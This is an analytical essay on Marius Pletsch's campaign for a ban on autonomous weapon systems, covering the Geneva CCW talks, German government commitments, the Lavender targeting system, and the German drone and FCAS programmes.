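# Marius Pletsch's arguments against autonomy in weapon systems and for a ban

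## Who Marius Pletsch is and what the dispute is about

Marius Pletsch is a German peace campaigner who wants an international treaty to prohibit autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human involvement. He has campaigned for a ban since at least 2019 with the peace society DFG-VK, and he writes about the subject for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), an antimilitarist research association in Tübingen. He mostly criticizes the German government, which twice promised to work for such a ban and in his view has done little to bring one about. Several countries, including the United States and Russia, have resisted a treaty. Manufacturers say a human will always make the final decision with the combat drones they are developing, but Pletsch thinks this assurance leaves many questions open.

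In March 2019 DFG-VK joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international alliance then backed by about a hundred peace and human rights organisations. It announced this in a press release, *Killer Roboter stoppen!*, and named Pletsch as its representative in the campaign. That August he travelled to Geneva to follow the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the first time DFG-VK had sent anyone.

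He also held a general office in the society as a member of the federal speakers' circle, which speaks for DFG-VK at national level. The members' magazine, DFG-VK's *ZivilCourage* (2020, 2022), lists him there. Its first issue of 2026 still prints his address beside those of Jürgen Grässlin and Thomas Carl Schwoerer, two colleagues from that circle, so he probably still speaks for the society in some capacity. It is less certain that he still handles autonomous weapons there, because by October 2024 DFG-VK had an officer, Elvin Çetin, whose work centred on regulating autonomy in weapon systems. Çetin and a colleague at the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom wrote the society's policy paper on the subject, *Feministische Außenpolitik in der Praxis* (Menninger and Çetin 2024). It proposes a way to regulation under the heading of feminist foreign policy. Pletsch did not write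 it, so its positions are not evidence of his.

### Two antimilitarist organisations

DFG-VK stands for Deutsche Friedensgesellschaft – Vereinigte KriegsdienstgegnerInnen, roughly "German Peace Society – United War Resisters". It is best known for advising conscientious objectors, and a new German law on military service has made that work central again. In DFG-VK's *ZivilCourage* (2026), Klaus Pfisterer, who coordinates the advice network, reported that applications for conscientious objector status rose from 2,998 in 2024 to 7,691 in 2025. He described the defence minister's plans as massive rearmament in equipment, personnel and ideology, and expected young people to refuse to serve in the trenches or as drone pilots.

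IMI is smaller and closer to research. It grew out of protests in Tübingen against the Kommando Spezialkräfte, a special forces unit that the German army set up in nearby Calw in 1996. Claudia Haydt, who was involved at the time, told the newspaper *taz* that the activists had hoped to give a few warnings and then be done with the subject (Güler 2026, *Jubiläum in der Friedensbewegung*), but the association is still publishing thirty years later. IMI's *English texts* describe it as mediating between the peace movement and the academic study of conflict. It also campaigns, and Pletsch signed as the person legally responsible for a leaflet, with IMI as his address, against the planned stationing of new American medium-range missiles in Germany. The leaflet also opposes European cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, and the organisations behind it reject Russian missiles of the same type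 too.

So his objection to autonomy is part of a wider rejection of rearmament. A critic can fairly suspect that someone from this background would oppose a new combat drone whatever software it ran. That suspicion does not weaken arguments such as whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian, which a defence minister could accept as easily as a pacifist. It is more relevant where he moves from autonomy to the cost or purpose of a whole arms programme. A reader who thinks Germany needs stronger armed forces may agree with him about the software and still want the aircraft.

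### Where a person decides in a drone attack

An armed drone is an unmanned aircraft that carries weapons and that a human crew flies by remote control. To attack a truck loaded with rockets, for example, the drone first has to fly to the area. Then a person or a machine has to search the ground, fix on the truck among the other vehicles, track it as it moves, and fire. Pletsch (2024), in *Vorboten des FCAS?*, lists searching for, fixing, tracking and destroying the target as the "critical functions" of a weapon. Flying to the area is navigation, which is not a critical function.

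With today's remotely flown drones, people make decisions at several points in this chain. According to Universität Hamburg's *Angriff ohne Vorwarnung*, superiors clear the target after the drone sights it, and the pilot then fires, often from the nearest military base but sometimes from as far away as Nevada, from which American crews carry out some attacks in the Middle East. In *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen*, Pletsch (2020) quoted to an audience of Social Democrats the stricter rules that the German defence ministry had written for its planned armed drones. The pilot was to be stationed in the area of operations. Except in self-defence, a military decision-maker, normally a staff officer or someone more senior, had to authorise the use of the weapon after consulting a legal adviser. The more likely civilian casualties were, the higher up the decision had to go.

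Software can take over these steps one at a time. If an image-recognition program finds the truck and keeps the camera on it, the crew still decides whether to shoot, but the program has picked out the target. If the program also fires without anyone releasing the weapon, the drone has become an autonomous weapon system, though the attack might look the same from the ground.

Much of the argument is about the cases in between. The staff officer might see a marked truck on the screen, have only a few seconds, know nothing about why the program marked it, and press "approve". Formally, a human has made the final decision. Campaigners respond that this is not enough. They call for meaningful human control, which requires a person to understand the particular use of force, decide on it and be able to stop it. This standard is harder to measure than to state, because it is unclear how many seconds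 are enough and how much the officer must know about the program.

Armed forces have a reason to want more autonomy. *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a report by the Bundestag's technology assessment office (TAB), explains that autonomy allows faster reactions in combat because it removes two delays: the time data take to reach a distant operator and the time the operator takes to decide and react. A person exercises control during the second delay, so a safeguard that gives the operator longer to think gives up part of the military advantage. This makes the dispute hard to settle with a compromise on procedure.

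Pletsch has described the weapons at issue both narrowly and broadly. In 2019 he said the campaign was aimed at weapons that would select and attack targets without human involvement. In 2024 he wrote of "autonomy in weapon systems", which also covers aircraft whose software is involved in the critical functions while a pilot formally makes the final decision. A treaty banning only the weapons he described in 2019 would not necessarily cover these aircraft.

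### How the Geneva talks work

Governments have discussed autonomous weapon systems in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty adopted in 1980 and in force since 1983. It covers conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, not nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Its detailed rules are in protocols, each on one kind of weapon or problem. The first three restrict fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. States added a fourth in 1995, against lasers meant to blind people permanently, and a fifth in 2003, on clearing explosive remnants of war. A ban on autonomous weapon systems could become a sixth, and some supporters of a ban see the laser protocol as their model. Pletsch explained this to German readers in a long article for IMI (2019), *Verbot von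 Killerrobotern* ("Ban on killer robots"), when the convention had 125 member states.

The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The advantage is that any text they adopt has the agreement of the states with the largest arsenals, and if enough governments then act on it, its rules can become customary international law and bind states that never signed. Pletsch accepts this but thinks that at most one protocol, the 1980 one on mines, has become customary law.

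Because the CCW works by consensus, the states with the most to lose determine how much progress it makes. Its mines protocol was so narrow that it hardly changed what armies did, and many governments found even the 1996 revision too weak on anti-personnel mines. A group that included Canada, Belgium and Germany therefore went outside the United Nations and produced the Ottawa Convention, which forbids its members to use, stockpile, make or transfer such mines. By 2019 it had 164 parties. When leading military powers blocked a CCW protocol on cluster munitions, Norway started separate negotiations in 2007, and the resulting convention came into force in 2010. Pletsch calls the CCW an "incubator" because government experts learn about a weapon there and states that want stricter rules find one another, even if they end up making the treaty elsewhere.

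In 2016 the members created a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapon systems, which has met since 2017. The group cannot negotiate a treaty. It can only recommend negotiations to the full membership, which would then have to grant a mandate. A single government can block this, either when the experts agree on their report or when the members decide what to do with it. In August 2019, the United States had explicit references to human control removed from the experts' report. Pletsch concluded that autumn that there was no negotiating mandate and no prospect of one.

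The experts also had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Pletsch noted in the IMI article that neither governments nor scholars had settled on one. Delegates had increasingly approached the problem through human control instead, which shifts attention from the machine's characteristics to the person's role. This explains why a dispute over two or three words in a report could take up days in Geneva.

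### What German governments promised

Pletsch judges the German government by its own commitments, which he quotes, and seldom by pacifist standards. The Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) governed together after the 2013 and 2017 elections, and both of their coalition agreements contain a passage on autonomous weapons.

In 2013 the parties promised that Germany would work for a "völkerrechtliche Ächtung", a ban under international law, of "fully automated" weapon systems that take the decision to use a weapon away from human beings. In the same sentence, they committed Germany to bringing armed drones into international disarmament and arms control agreements. DFG-VK left out the commitment on drones when it quoted the sentence in its press release. Pletsch quoted the full sentence a few months later.

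The wording changed in 2018, when the parties rejected "autonomous" weapon systems that are "der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen" (outside human control) and said they wanted to ban them worldwide.

The second promise may cover less than the first, although it sounds stronger because it adds an outright rejection. A "fully automated" weapon can follow fixed rules without anyone deciding on the individual shot, and it might not count as "autonomous", depending on the definition. Pletsch saw a contradiction here, because the definition Germany had meanwhile submitted in Geneva treated automated systems as acceptable and only autonomous ones as a problem. Both promises also leave open how much a human must do before a decision counts as human. A government could comply with the wording of either while buying aircraft that propose targets for a pilot to confirm.

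Coalition agreements are political commitments that no court enforces, so he is alleging inconsistency rather than a breach of the law. The charge is a good one in Germany because a minister who rejects it has to explain away their own programme.

### His writings on autonomy

Pletsch's body of work on the subject is small, and its parts served different purposes. The press release of 19 March 2019 came out six days before a round of talks in Geneva and was meant to put pressure on the German government. In it, DFG-VK quoted Pletsch as calling the government's course worrying and demanding that Germany speak up clearly for a worldwide ban. These are short campaign statements with little argument.

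The October 2019 article is the fullest statement of his views on a treaty. Over three pages of IMI's magazine *Ausdruck*, he explains the CCW, reports on the August session he had attended and criticises the German position in detail. But he gives only one paragraph to the case against the weapons themselves. In it he asks whether reducing a person to data points is compatible with human dignity, and reports a worry that others have voiced about arms races and the spread of the weapons. He presents his judgements on German policy much more clearly as his own.

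On 9 December 2020 Pletsch spoke to the Baden-Württemberg branch of DL21, an association of the SPD's left wing, while the party was arguing over whether to arm the leased Heron TP drone. His slides deal mostly with procurement and the conditions SPD politicians had set. At the end he turns to autonomy, noting that both coalition agreements had called for rejecting fully automated weapons and that the government had not followed through in Geneva.

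He then turned to future aircraft. In December 2023 Greenpeace published his study *Flug ins Ungewisse* ("Flight into the Unknown") on FCAS, the French, German and Spanish air combat programme. Archambault (2026) records in *The Restructuring of FCAS* that the programme's joint fighter has since failed. The best-known result of Pletsch's study is a total cost of 1.1 to 2 trillion euros up to at least the 2070s, which Wagner (2026) still quoted in IMI's magazine. Pletsch's analysis of 14 June 2024, written after the Berlin air show, covers Airbus's Wingman, a combat drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and smaller drones from the arms makers MBDA and Diehl. He connects his two subjects most directly here, because he can point to actual products that rely on artificial intelligence in the critical functions. The analysis appeared with IMI's usual notice that a text does not necessarily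 reflect the association's opinion.

His later work for IMI deals with disarmament more broadly. In the December 2025 issue of IMI's *Ausdruck*, he wrote about an appeal for disarmament by peace organisations. Jutta Weber, a professor who studies technology, wrote the article on AI in warfare in the same issue.

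## Why he objects to weapons that select and attack targets themselves

Pletsch's October 2019 IMI article raises four objections to the weapons themselves, all in one paragraph. People could lose control over the critical functions, the weapons might be unable to follow the laws of war, they might violate human dignity, and they could set off arms races and spread to new users. He argues only the legal objection himself. He raises dignity as a question, and he reports the worries about control, arms races and spread without saying whose they are.

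### Control and the laws of war

Pletsch writes that there is particular concern that algorithms or "artificial intelligence" could make it impossible to guarantee meaningful human control over the critical functions. He does not explain how people would lose this control. Dahlmann and Dickow describe a gradual process in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the German foreign policy institute SWP. Unmanned systems collect more data than a person can look through, so software filters the data and offers the operator a few options. The operator may not understand how the software arrived at them. As the data grow, the software takes over more of the decision and the operator becomes a supervisor, so human control can disappear without anyone deciding to build an autonomous weapon.

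Pletsch doubts that anyone could use autonomous weapons lawfully, because he sees no prospect of them complying with two rules of humanitarian law in combat. The first requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. The second, proportionality, forbids attacks if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

A camera and a program can recognise a tank fairly easily, but whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals depends on context. Proportionality requires weighing lives against military gain, and the two have no common unit. Dahlmann and Dickow knew of no technical way to turn the legal principles into machine rules. They added that the law addresses human beings, so a human would have to decide even if engineers found a way.

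Better technology would not weaken that second argument, but it is most likely to weaken the objection Pletsch states most firmly, his doubt about what machines can recognise. Image recognition has improved a lot since 2019. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, an article on how to argue for a ban, advises against relying mainly on distinction, because engineers might solve that problem.

### Would machines behave better than soldiers?

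Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who has advised the Pentagon, argued in 2009 that machines will be able to act more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that approaches too fast, while a robot has no life to protect and can wait until it detects a weapon. A robot also does not take revenge, as a soldier might after a friend is killed.

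Human soldiers do make terrible mistakes. On 29 August 2021, a strike by a non-autonomous American drone in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who had worked for a US aid group for years, and nine other people, seven of them children. American intelligence had mistaken them for Islamic State fighters.

This case appears in *Targeted ? Killing*, a statement that rejects Arkin's argument. FIfF, an association of computer scientists for peace, published it in April 2024 with IMI and a working group against armed drones. They called for targeted killing with systems such as Lavender to be outlawed as a war crime. Lavender is software that the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. IMI joined as an organisation and the text does not name Pletsch, so it is evidence of IMI's position rather than his.

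The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham had revealed Lavender that month. As Menninger and Çetin summarise his reporting, the program scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, based on data such as communication patterns. A second program, Where's Daddy?, raised an alert when a marked person came home. According to the statement, the army then bombed the house, mostly at night and with the family inside.

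Israeli intelligence staff had checked random samples of several hundred marked people by hand and found that about 90 percent had been marked correctly. Those wrongly marked included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a fighter. On some days the list had up to 37,000 names. If the error rate in the samples held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not fighters. Soldiers also told Abraham that in the first weeks the army accepted 5 to 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking target.

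These figures are uncertain. IMI (2024) noted that Abraham's earlier report on a related system rested mainly on statements by current and former Israeli military personnel. FIfF and its partners concede that nobody outside the army knows how the staff checked the samples or what legal standard they applied.

An accuracy of 90 percent is hard to judge without knowing how often officers would have been wrong when choosing targets by hand, so Lavender does not refute Arkin on accuracy. It is a bigger problem for his claim about ethics, because people set the number of civilian deaths that the army would accept, and a machine that followed this rule perfectly would have killed the same civilians. One soldier told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is very close to Arkin's reasoning. He added that the machine did it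 coldly, which made it easier. Arkin expects a machine without emotions to act without fear or anger, but it also lacks the reluctance to kill that sometimes holds a soldier back.

Officers approved Lavender's targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but they reportedly had blanket permission to act on its results without checking them thoroughly or looking at the raw data. Habsora, a related system that mostly proposes buildings, produced 12,000 targets in two weeks, or more than 850 a day, and Menninger and Çetin write that people reviewed them only superficially. A rule that a human must approve every attack would have changed little, which supports the campaigners' demand for meaningful control. A ban on weapons that attack "without human involvement", as Pletsch described the aim in 2019, would not have covered Lavender. Menninger and Çetin want international rules to include such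 systems.

### Dignity

Pletsch asks whether it is compatible with human dignity to reduce a person to data points that lead to their death once processed in the weapon's "black box", a program whose workings people cannot follow. Dahlmann and Dickow think it is not. They argue that a robot does not understand what it means to kill, so the person it selects becomes a mere object, and that no technical improvement can change this. Frank Sauer, who teaches at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, concedes in *Künstliche Intelligenz in den Streitkräften* (2018) that it may make no difference to the dead whether a person or an algorithm killed them. He thinks the harm is to a society that no longer has the killing on its conscience.

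One can object that an artillery shell understands nothing either, and that a gunner firing at coordinates may never see who is there. A defender of the argument would probably reply that the gunner's side at least chose that place and has to live with the choice. But that reply makes the argument depend on someone having thought seriously about the target, which does not happen in many ordinary attacks. The argument also applies to Lavender, which turned people into scores before any officer saw their names. Dignity is a serious reason for concern about both Lavender and autonomous weapons, but it does not clearly separate autonomous weapons from other ways of killing.

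Pletsch's question is also a weak objection to weapons that target incoming rockets. Menninger and Çetin demand a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as part of a two-tier approach that would regulate other autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross also supports such a ban. Pletsch's question supports a ban on weapons that target people better than it supports the general ban he campaigns for.

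### Arms races, escalation and responsibility

Pletsch does not explain why autonomous weapons could cause arms races or spread, including to non-state groups, but Dahlmann and Dickow do. If one side has weapons that react much faster than people, its opponents will feel that they need them too. Many of the sensors and programs come from the larger civilian market, and adapting them takes relatively little effort. This would also make export controls and inspections difficult. The worry about armed groups is therefore well founded, but it is not a very good argument for a treaty, because militias that build weapons from commercial parts would not be parties to it.

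His article contains no argument about accountability or unintended escalation. Menninger and Çetin briefly mention that it is hard to define who controls such a weapon and who is responsible for its use. Sauer calls this a responsibility gap. If an autonomous weapon unlawfully kills civilians, the commander may not have foreseen it, and the programmer may have finished the software years earlier.

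FIfF and IMI take a stricter view in their statement, arguing that soldiers cannot hand responsibility to a machine and that whoever orders the use of a system like Lavender has made the basic ethical decision. Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024) adds that violations remain attributable to the state that uses the system. These views are compatible, because a state can be liable even if no individual had the knowledge or intent that a criminal conviction usually requires. The gap therefore mainly concerns the punishment of individuals.

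Menninger and Çetin write that AI speeds up war, but others make the argument about escalation. Jürgen Altmann of TU Dortmund told the Bundestag that a system might misread a sudden movement, or suffer a simple programming error, and "shoot back" at an attack that never happened. Hostile armies cannot test their systems together beforehand, so nobody can predict how the systems would react to each other. Sauer compares the danger to the flash crashes that trading algorithms have caused on financial markets. A human supervisor would have only seconds to decide, and would lose their own weapons if they held back and the attack was real. A stop button would not help much, so the systems would have to be slower or further apart.

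### The military case for speed and for working without a radio link

TAB lists two main military attractions of autonomous weapons: they react faster, and they need no radio link to a base station. When a remotely controlled system loses its link, the operators usually have to abort the mission, which can endanger their own soldiers. An enemy can therefore disable such a system by jamming the signal. A rule that someone must be able to stop every attack until the last moment would keep armed forces from using autonomous weapons where jamming is heaviest.

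Speed matters most in defence against missiles and shells, where people may have no time to decide. The Patriot air defence system, which the Bundeswehr uses, can select and attack targets on its own. Sauer wants to keep this kind of autonomy provided that the system is fixed in place (on a ship or in a camp, for example), responds only to direct attacks by inanimate objects, carries out a few predictable actions, and operates where the risk to civilians is very low. For nearly all other weapons, software could at most select targets that a person must then approve for attack.

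Pletsch's article does not mention an exception of this kind. Taken literally, a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement would cover Patriot's automatic operation. This is hard to justify on grounds of dignity or the protection of civilians when the weapon is shooting at mortar shells aimed at a camp.

### The German definition

Pletsch criticizes more sharply the definition of autonomous weapons that Germany had submitted in Geneva. As he describes it, a system is autonomous only if it can, for example, assess a changing situation and respond without relying on given goals, then reason and decide on the best approach. The definition also includes the ability to learn and "self-awareness", which Pletsch notes could mean either self-perception or self-consciousness in German. The two differ greatly, since even a drone that monitors its own fuel has self-perception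 in a weak sense.

He calls the definition highly problematic because machines with such abilities are still far off, which makes the issue look less urgent. The definition would also exclude the combat aircraft and the tank that Germany wanted to develop with European partners, though he offers this only as a possible reason for the government's ambivalence.

A crew might give a loitering munition the signal profile of an air defence radar and send it to circle over an area of 100 square kilometres for up to two hours. If it picks up a matching signal, it dives and destroys the radar and itself, without anyone on the crew having seen that radar or approved that attack.

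Under the German definition, the munition is merely automated, and therefore acceptable, because it compares signals with a profile that people gave it and does not reason, learn or set its own goals. Under a test based on human control, it is autonomous because no person decided on this particular target. Sauer reaches the same conclusion about the Israeli Harpy, which searches for radars in much the same way.

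That alone does not mean the munition should be illegal. The Geneva experts' latest draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), would require users to be able to anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It also accepts a self-destruct mechanism as an alternative to switching the weapon off in time. The radar munition might well meet these requirements. It would fail the stricter standard of meaningful human control, because the crew chose only a kind of target and did not decide on the particular attack.

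Now suppose the munition carries a camera and a program trained to recognise armed men. The German definition classifies it the same way as before, as long as the program does not reason or learn during the flight. Under the draft, the munition would be much harder to defend, because the crew cannot anticipate who will walk through the area with a rifle. Pletsch does not discuss such a case, but it supports his criticism, since the definition puts both munitions in the same harmless category.

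His opponents can reply that predictable behaviour is a merit. Brigadier General Gerald Funke, whom Pletsch quotes, said in 2019 that the Bundeswehr's automated weapons follow preprogrammed algorithms and have predictable effects. The drafters in Geneva want predictability too. But Funke also said that the Bundeswehr has no autonomous weapons, while Sauer counts its Patriot systems as fully autonomous.

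It is less clear how much the definition mattered to German policy. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, Germany said at the April 2018 talks that states should not treat a working definition as a goal in itself. Dahlmann and Dickow wrote that Germany had no working definition. The text Pletsch attacks was therefore probably a contribution to the discussion rather than settled policy. China also set a high bar, wanting to include only weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they are running. Noel Sharkey, speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018), objected to this approach at the same meeting, warning that definitions based on artificial intelligence would distract from the key issues.

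The German government later moved towards defining autonomous weapons by their lack of human control. Bundestag members quoted its view that such weapons are subject to "no framework of human control", and asked whether this includes a weapon that people can only start and abort. The question matters because almost every weapon has someone who launches it. If a government accepted the launch as a sufficient framework, it would again exempt the radar munition.

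### Do such weapons already exist?

Pletsch describes autonomous weapons as "anything but science fiction." He cites a 2017 count by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI of 381 systems with autonomous functions, and adds that it left out munitions and delivery systems such as cruise missiles. But autonomous functions include navigation, such as a drone's ability to fly itself home after losing its radio link. The count shows that autonomy was already common in military technology, but not how many systems could select and attack a target. Pletsch's wording is accurate, but a quick reader will probably take the 381 systems for autonomous weapons.

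Pletsch was right that the problem had arrived by 2019, but he could have made the point better with a few examples, such as Harpy and Patriot, which both existed when he wrote. Menninger and Çetin add that the manufacturer advertises the Mini Harpy, a smaller loitering munition, as having a fully autonomous mode. Many other loitering munitions still need human approval for an attack, but this step can be removed. However, the clearest examples at the time attacked radars and incoming missiles, and his objections about civilians and dignity are weakest for those targets. The best-known report of an attack on people came a year later from Libya, where a Turkish Kargu-2 drone may have selected and attacked targets without direct human control, though how autonomous it was remains disputed.

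## From armed drones to autonomous combat aircraft in Germany

In his December 2020 talk to the SPD's left wing, Pletsch discussed three projects in the order the Bundeswehr expected to receive them. The Heron TP, which Germany was leasing, is an Israeli drone that a crew flies by remote control. The Eurodrone, a European drone of the same class, was due from 2028. FCAS, in which uncrewed remote carriers were to accompany a new fighter, was due between 2035 and 2040.

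Pletsch's slides do not state that armed drones lead to autonomous aircraft, though a listener could easily infer it. DL21 (2020) was more explicit, writing in its announcement of a discussion with Jürgen Altmann that autumn that peace researchers and activists were increasingly worried that arming drones would bring fully automated weapons closer.

The worry is that arming its drones makes Germany more likely to end up with autonomous weapons. If this is true, it is a reason to oppose missiles on the Heron TP even if a human always fires them. Most of what Pletsch presents supports a weaker claim, that the same programmes and companies are involved in both technologies. This is only a reason to watch drone programmes closely.

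### Heron TP, Eurodrone and FCAS

In June 2018, two Bundestag committees approved a lease of five Heron TP drones until about 2029. Pletsch put the cost at 897 million to 1.4 billion euros, including 50 million to prepare the drones to carry missiles. The lease did not include weapons, and the Bundestag had not yet decided whether to arm the drones. The SPD had refused to buy munitions in 2017, and the 2018 coalition agreement called for a legal and ethical review before a separate Bundestag decision.

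The clearest connection Pletsch drew between the Heron TP and the Eurodrone was industrial. Hans-Peter Bartels, then the Bundestag's commissioner for the armed forces, said in 2016 that choosing the Heron TP would help the plans for a European drone. Pletsch suggested two possible reasons, neither related to autonomy: European companies would gain practical know-how, and the Israeli manufacturer, IAI, was less restrictive with its documents.

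Pletsch had already reported in an article for IMI (2016) that the defence ministry planned, in its aviation strategy, for the Eurodrone to operate within FCAS, alongside existing fighters and a future combat aircraft that might fly with or without a crew. He also mentioned Sagitta, a research project on a highly autonomous combat drone, which was supposed to provide lessons for an operational drone.

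According to the same article, drones like the Heron TP are slow and have no stealth features, so they can fly safely only where their own side controls the airspace. Uncrewed combat aircraft are supposed to help win that control from an enemy air force. Such an enemy can probably also jam radio links, which is a reason for autonomy in FCAS that hardly existed in Afghanistan.

### The SPD's six conditions

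In a letter of 2 July 2020, the SPD set six conditions for arming drones. A day later, the defence ministry (BMVg) sent the Bundestag its case for armed drones, *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag zur Debatte* (2020), with an annex of fifteen principles for their use. Pletsch checked the SPD's conditions against these principles.

| SPD condition | What the ministry wrote | Pletsch's verdict |
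|---|---|---|
| Explicit ban on extralegal killings | Such killings are out of the question | Unclear |
| Categorical rejection of fully automated drones and other weapons | Germany rejects weapons entirely outside human control | Unclear |
| Binding, published concept for using drones | Fifteen principles in the annex | No comment |
| Use only where the Bundestag's mandate explicitly provides for it | The mandate sets the mission, the area and the capabilities | Not met |
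| Headquarters and control units in the country of deployment | The pilot is in the area of operations | No comment |
| Care and psychological support for crews | Rest periods, training, talks with psychologists | No comment |

He probably passed over three conditions because the ministry had largely met them. He considered the condition on mandates unmet because the ministry's principles mention only capabilities. The Bundestag has to approve every armed deployment abroad, but a mandate could authorize a capability, such as protecting convoys from the air, without using the word "drone".

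The ministry ruled out extralegal killings in strong terms, but Pletsch still called the matter "unclear" because the government's legal position remained vague. He had a point, since a promise not to kill illegally covers only what the government itself considers illegal.

Pletsch raised a similar objection about fully automated weapons. The ministry rejected weapons that are "gänzlich" (entirely) outside human control and said it was working for an international ban. Pletsch answered that the government had not kept this promise in Geneva and that its demanding definition of autonomy was inadequate for the problem. A drone that chooses its own targets while a crew watches and can abort is not entirely outside human control, so the ministry's rejection does not cover it. The condition also covered "other weapon systems", whereas the ministry's principles apply only to drones with a pilot.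 He could therefore accept that the Heron TP was not autonomous and still call the condition unclear.

### The ministry's case for armed drones

The ministry defined armed drones as aircraft that licensed military pilots fly and that are "therefore not autonomous". On this view, arming a drone changes which aircraft carries the missile but not who decides to attack. The ministry compared the procedure to the one for its Tornado jets in the mission against Islamic State. The drone's crew reports a hostile act to a command post, where staff see the same video, check the rules of engagement and may approve an attack. The crew then receives a clearly defined target, and the commander of the troops on the ground normally calls in the strike. Officers from the participating countries can also watch and can veto the attack.

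Under these rules, more people examine the target than when a fighter pilot attacks alone. The ministry added that a crew can often abort a drone attack more easily than an attack with weapons fired from far away. In this respect, an armed drone could be further from autonomy than a cruise missile.

The reasons for arming had little to do with autonomy either. On 31 August 2019, German soldiers in Kunduz watched through an unarmed drone as the Taliban set up launchers and fired eight rockets at their camp. Four landed inside, but nobody was hurt. The ministry argued that an armed drone could have destroyed the launchers at once. In a DFG-VK (2020) press release, the organisation's political director, Michael Schulze von Glaßer, replied that the best protection for soldiers would be to end all foreign deployments. This is consistent for a pacifist organisation, but it does not help a soldier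 whom the Bundestag has already sent abroad. SWP (2020) raised more practical doubts. It considered five drones too few to protect all convoys and camps, and the Heron TP less useful against a regular army because it is slow and easy to attack.

During the ministry's public debate, critics asked whether drones were a further step towards automating and eventually "autonomising" military action. The ministry answered that people would always decide on the use of armed drones and their weapons, and promised to address autonomy in a later chapter. That chapter describes the chain of command, care for crews and the rules of engagement for piloted drones, but does not return to the question.

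The ministry's definition of an armed drone does not settle this question. A successor to the Heron TP that selected its own targets would fall outside the definition, so the ministry's assurance would not apply to it. The ministry was right that arming the Heron TP was not a decision for autonomy, but it may have made a later decision for autonomy easier.

### The Wingman and the remote carriers

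At the Berlin air show in June 2024, three manufacturers presented uncrewed aircraft that might later fly with FCAS. In his analysis for IMI, Pletsch asked what the aircraft revealed about the companies' assumptions.

Airbus showed a full-size model of the Wingman, a stealthy combat drone 15.5 metres long, almost the length of a Eurofighter. It carries weapons in internal bays, jams enemy radar and communications, and attacks targets in the air and on the ground. A fighter pilot could send it ahead on the riskiest tasks and stay at a distance. Airbus wanted it to fly with the Eurofighter from the early 2030s and offered it at a third of the price of a crewed fighter. Pletsch noted that nobody had said which fighter, so the figure means little.

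The remote carriers are smaller. MBDA's RCM2 is less than four metres long, has a range of more than 500 kilometres and can carry missiles, a warhead, jammers or sensors. Large numbers of them are supposed to overwhelm an enemy's defences. MBDA planned demonstrations for 2028 and service from the early 2030s. Diehl's Feanix weighs less than 300 kilograms and can be launched from aircraft, land or water. Diehl planned to have a prototype by about 2028. It also argued that crewed aircraft would become so expensive that armed forces would have to move some of their capabilities to uncrewed ones.

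Pletsch's central point is that these systems rely on artificial intelligence in the critical functions, as well as for flying and combining sensor data. He gives no source for this, and the company statements he quotes are vaguer. Diehl said its carriers act "highly automated" and independently of the aircraft that launches them. Gundbert Scherf, co-head of Helsing, the German company that was to develop the Wingman's AI with Airbus, said the most dangerous parts of an uncrewed mission need a high degree of autonomy. Both statements could describe AI in the critical functions, or only navigation and evasion. Pletsch's claim is plausible, but the article does not prove it.

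He drew three conclusions:

- The companies want to deliver by the early 2030s because of the rearmament that Russia's invasion of Ukraine accelerated. How the new aircraft would work with existing ones remains unclear, partly because Germany has no substantive position on autonomy and international rules are missing.
- The companies designed these products to be available before FCAS and without it, which suggests that they were unsure whether the joint project would survive.
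- They advertise low unit costs because they expect governments to buy only a few of the new fighters, at an "astronomical" price, and hope to sell drones in large numbers.

His expectation about the price fits his Greenpeace study. Jürgen Wagner writes for IMI that the study's total of more than a trillion euros includes procurement and decades of upkeep, while estimates for development alone were around 100 billion.

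### Who keeps the final decision?

Airbus said that the pilots in the fighters would always control the mission and have the final say. Scherf likewise said that the human operator would always make the decision. Pletsch replied that very many questions remain open, but did not list them.

Pletsch's own material suggests that a pilot's approval could become a formality. MBDA wrote that in principle any operator in the network could lead a swarm of its carriers or take it over from someone else. A pilot flying a fighter in combat while several carriers report targets may have only a moment for each target. Low drone prices increase this risk because they allow more drones for each pilot.

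Some defence researchers accept this danger and still want the aircraft. In Metis' *Unbemannte Systeme* (2022), Frank Sauer argues that the Bundeswehr needs many more unmanned systems, including loitering munitions. He wants Germany to combine them with a published doctrine and more active arms control. The doctrine would avoid unnecessarily delegating life-and-death decisions to machines, preserve legal responsibility and prevent a general acceleration of operations to machine speed. It would also reject weapons that target people by features such as face, gait or body heat.

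Sauer complained that Germany had no such document, while France had adopted guidelines and the Pentagon was revising its own. He and Pletsch therefore agree that Germany lacked one, but they disagree on whether it should buy the weapons in the meantime. Sauer's approach protects human control only if Germany adopts the doctrine before it receives the weapons.

### What followed the decision to arm the Heron TP

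The SPD's opposition delayed the arming of the Heron TP until Russia invaded Ukraine. In April 2022, under the SPD chancellor Olaf Scholz, the Bundestag's defence committee approved 140 missiles for the drones at a cost of 152.6 million euros, according to an agency report on SpaceWar. The Heron TP did not fly in German airspace until May 2024. In *ILA 2026*, which covered the drone's first public flying display two years later, Jennings (2026) still described it as a reconnaissance aircraft.

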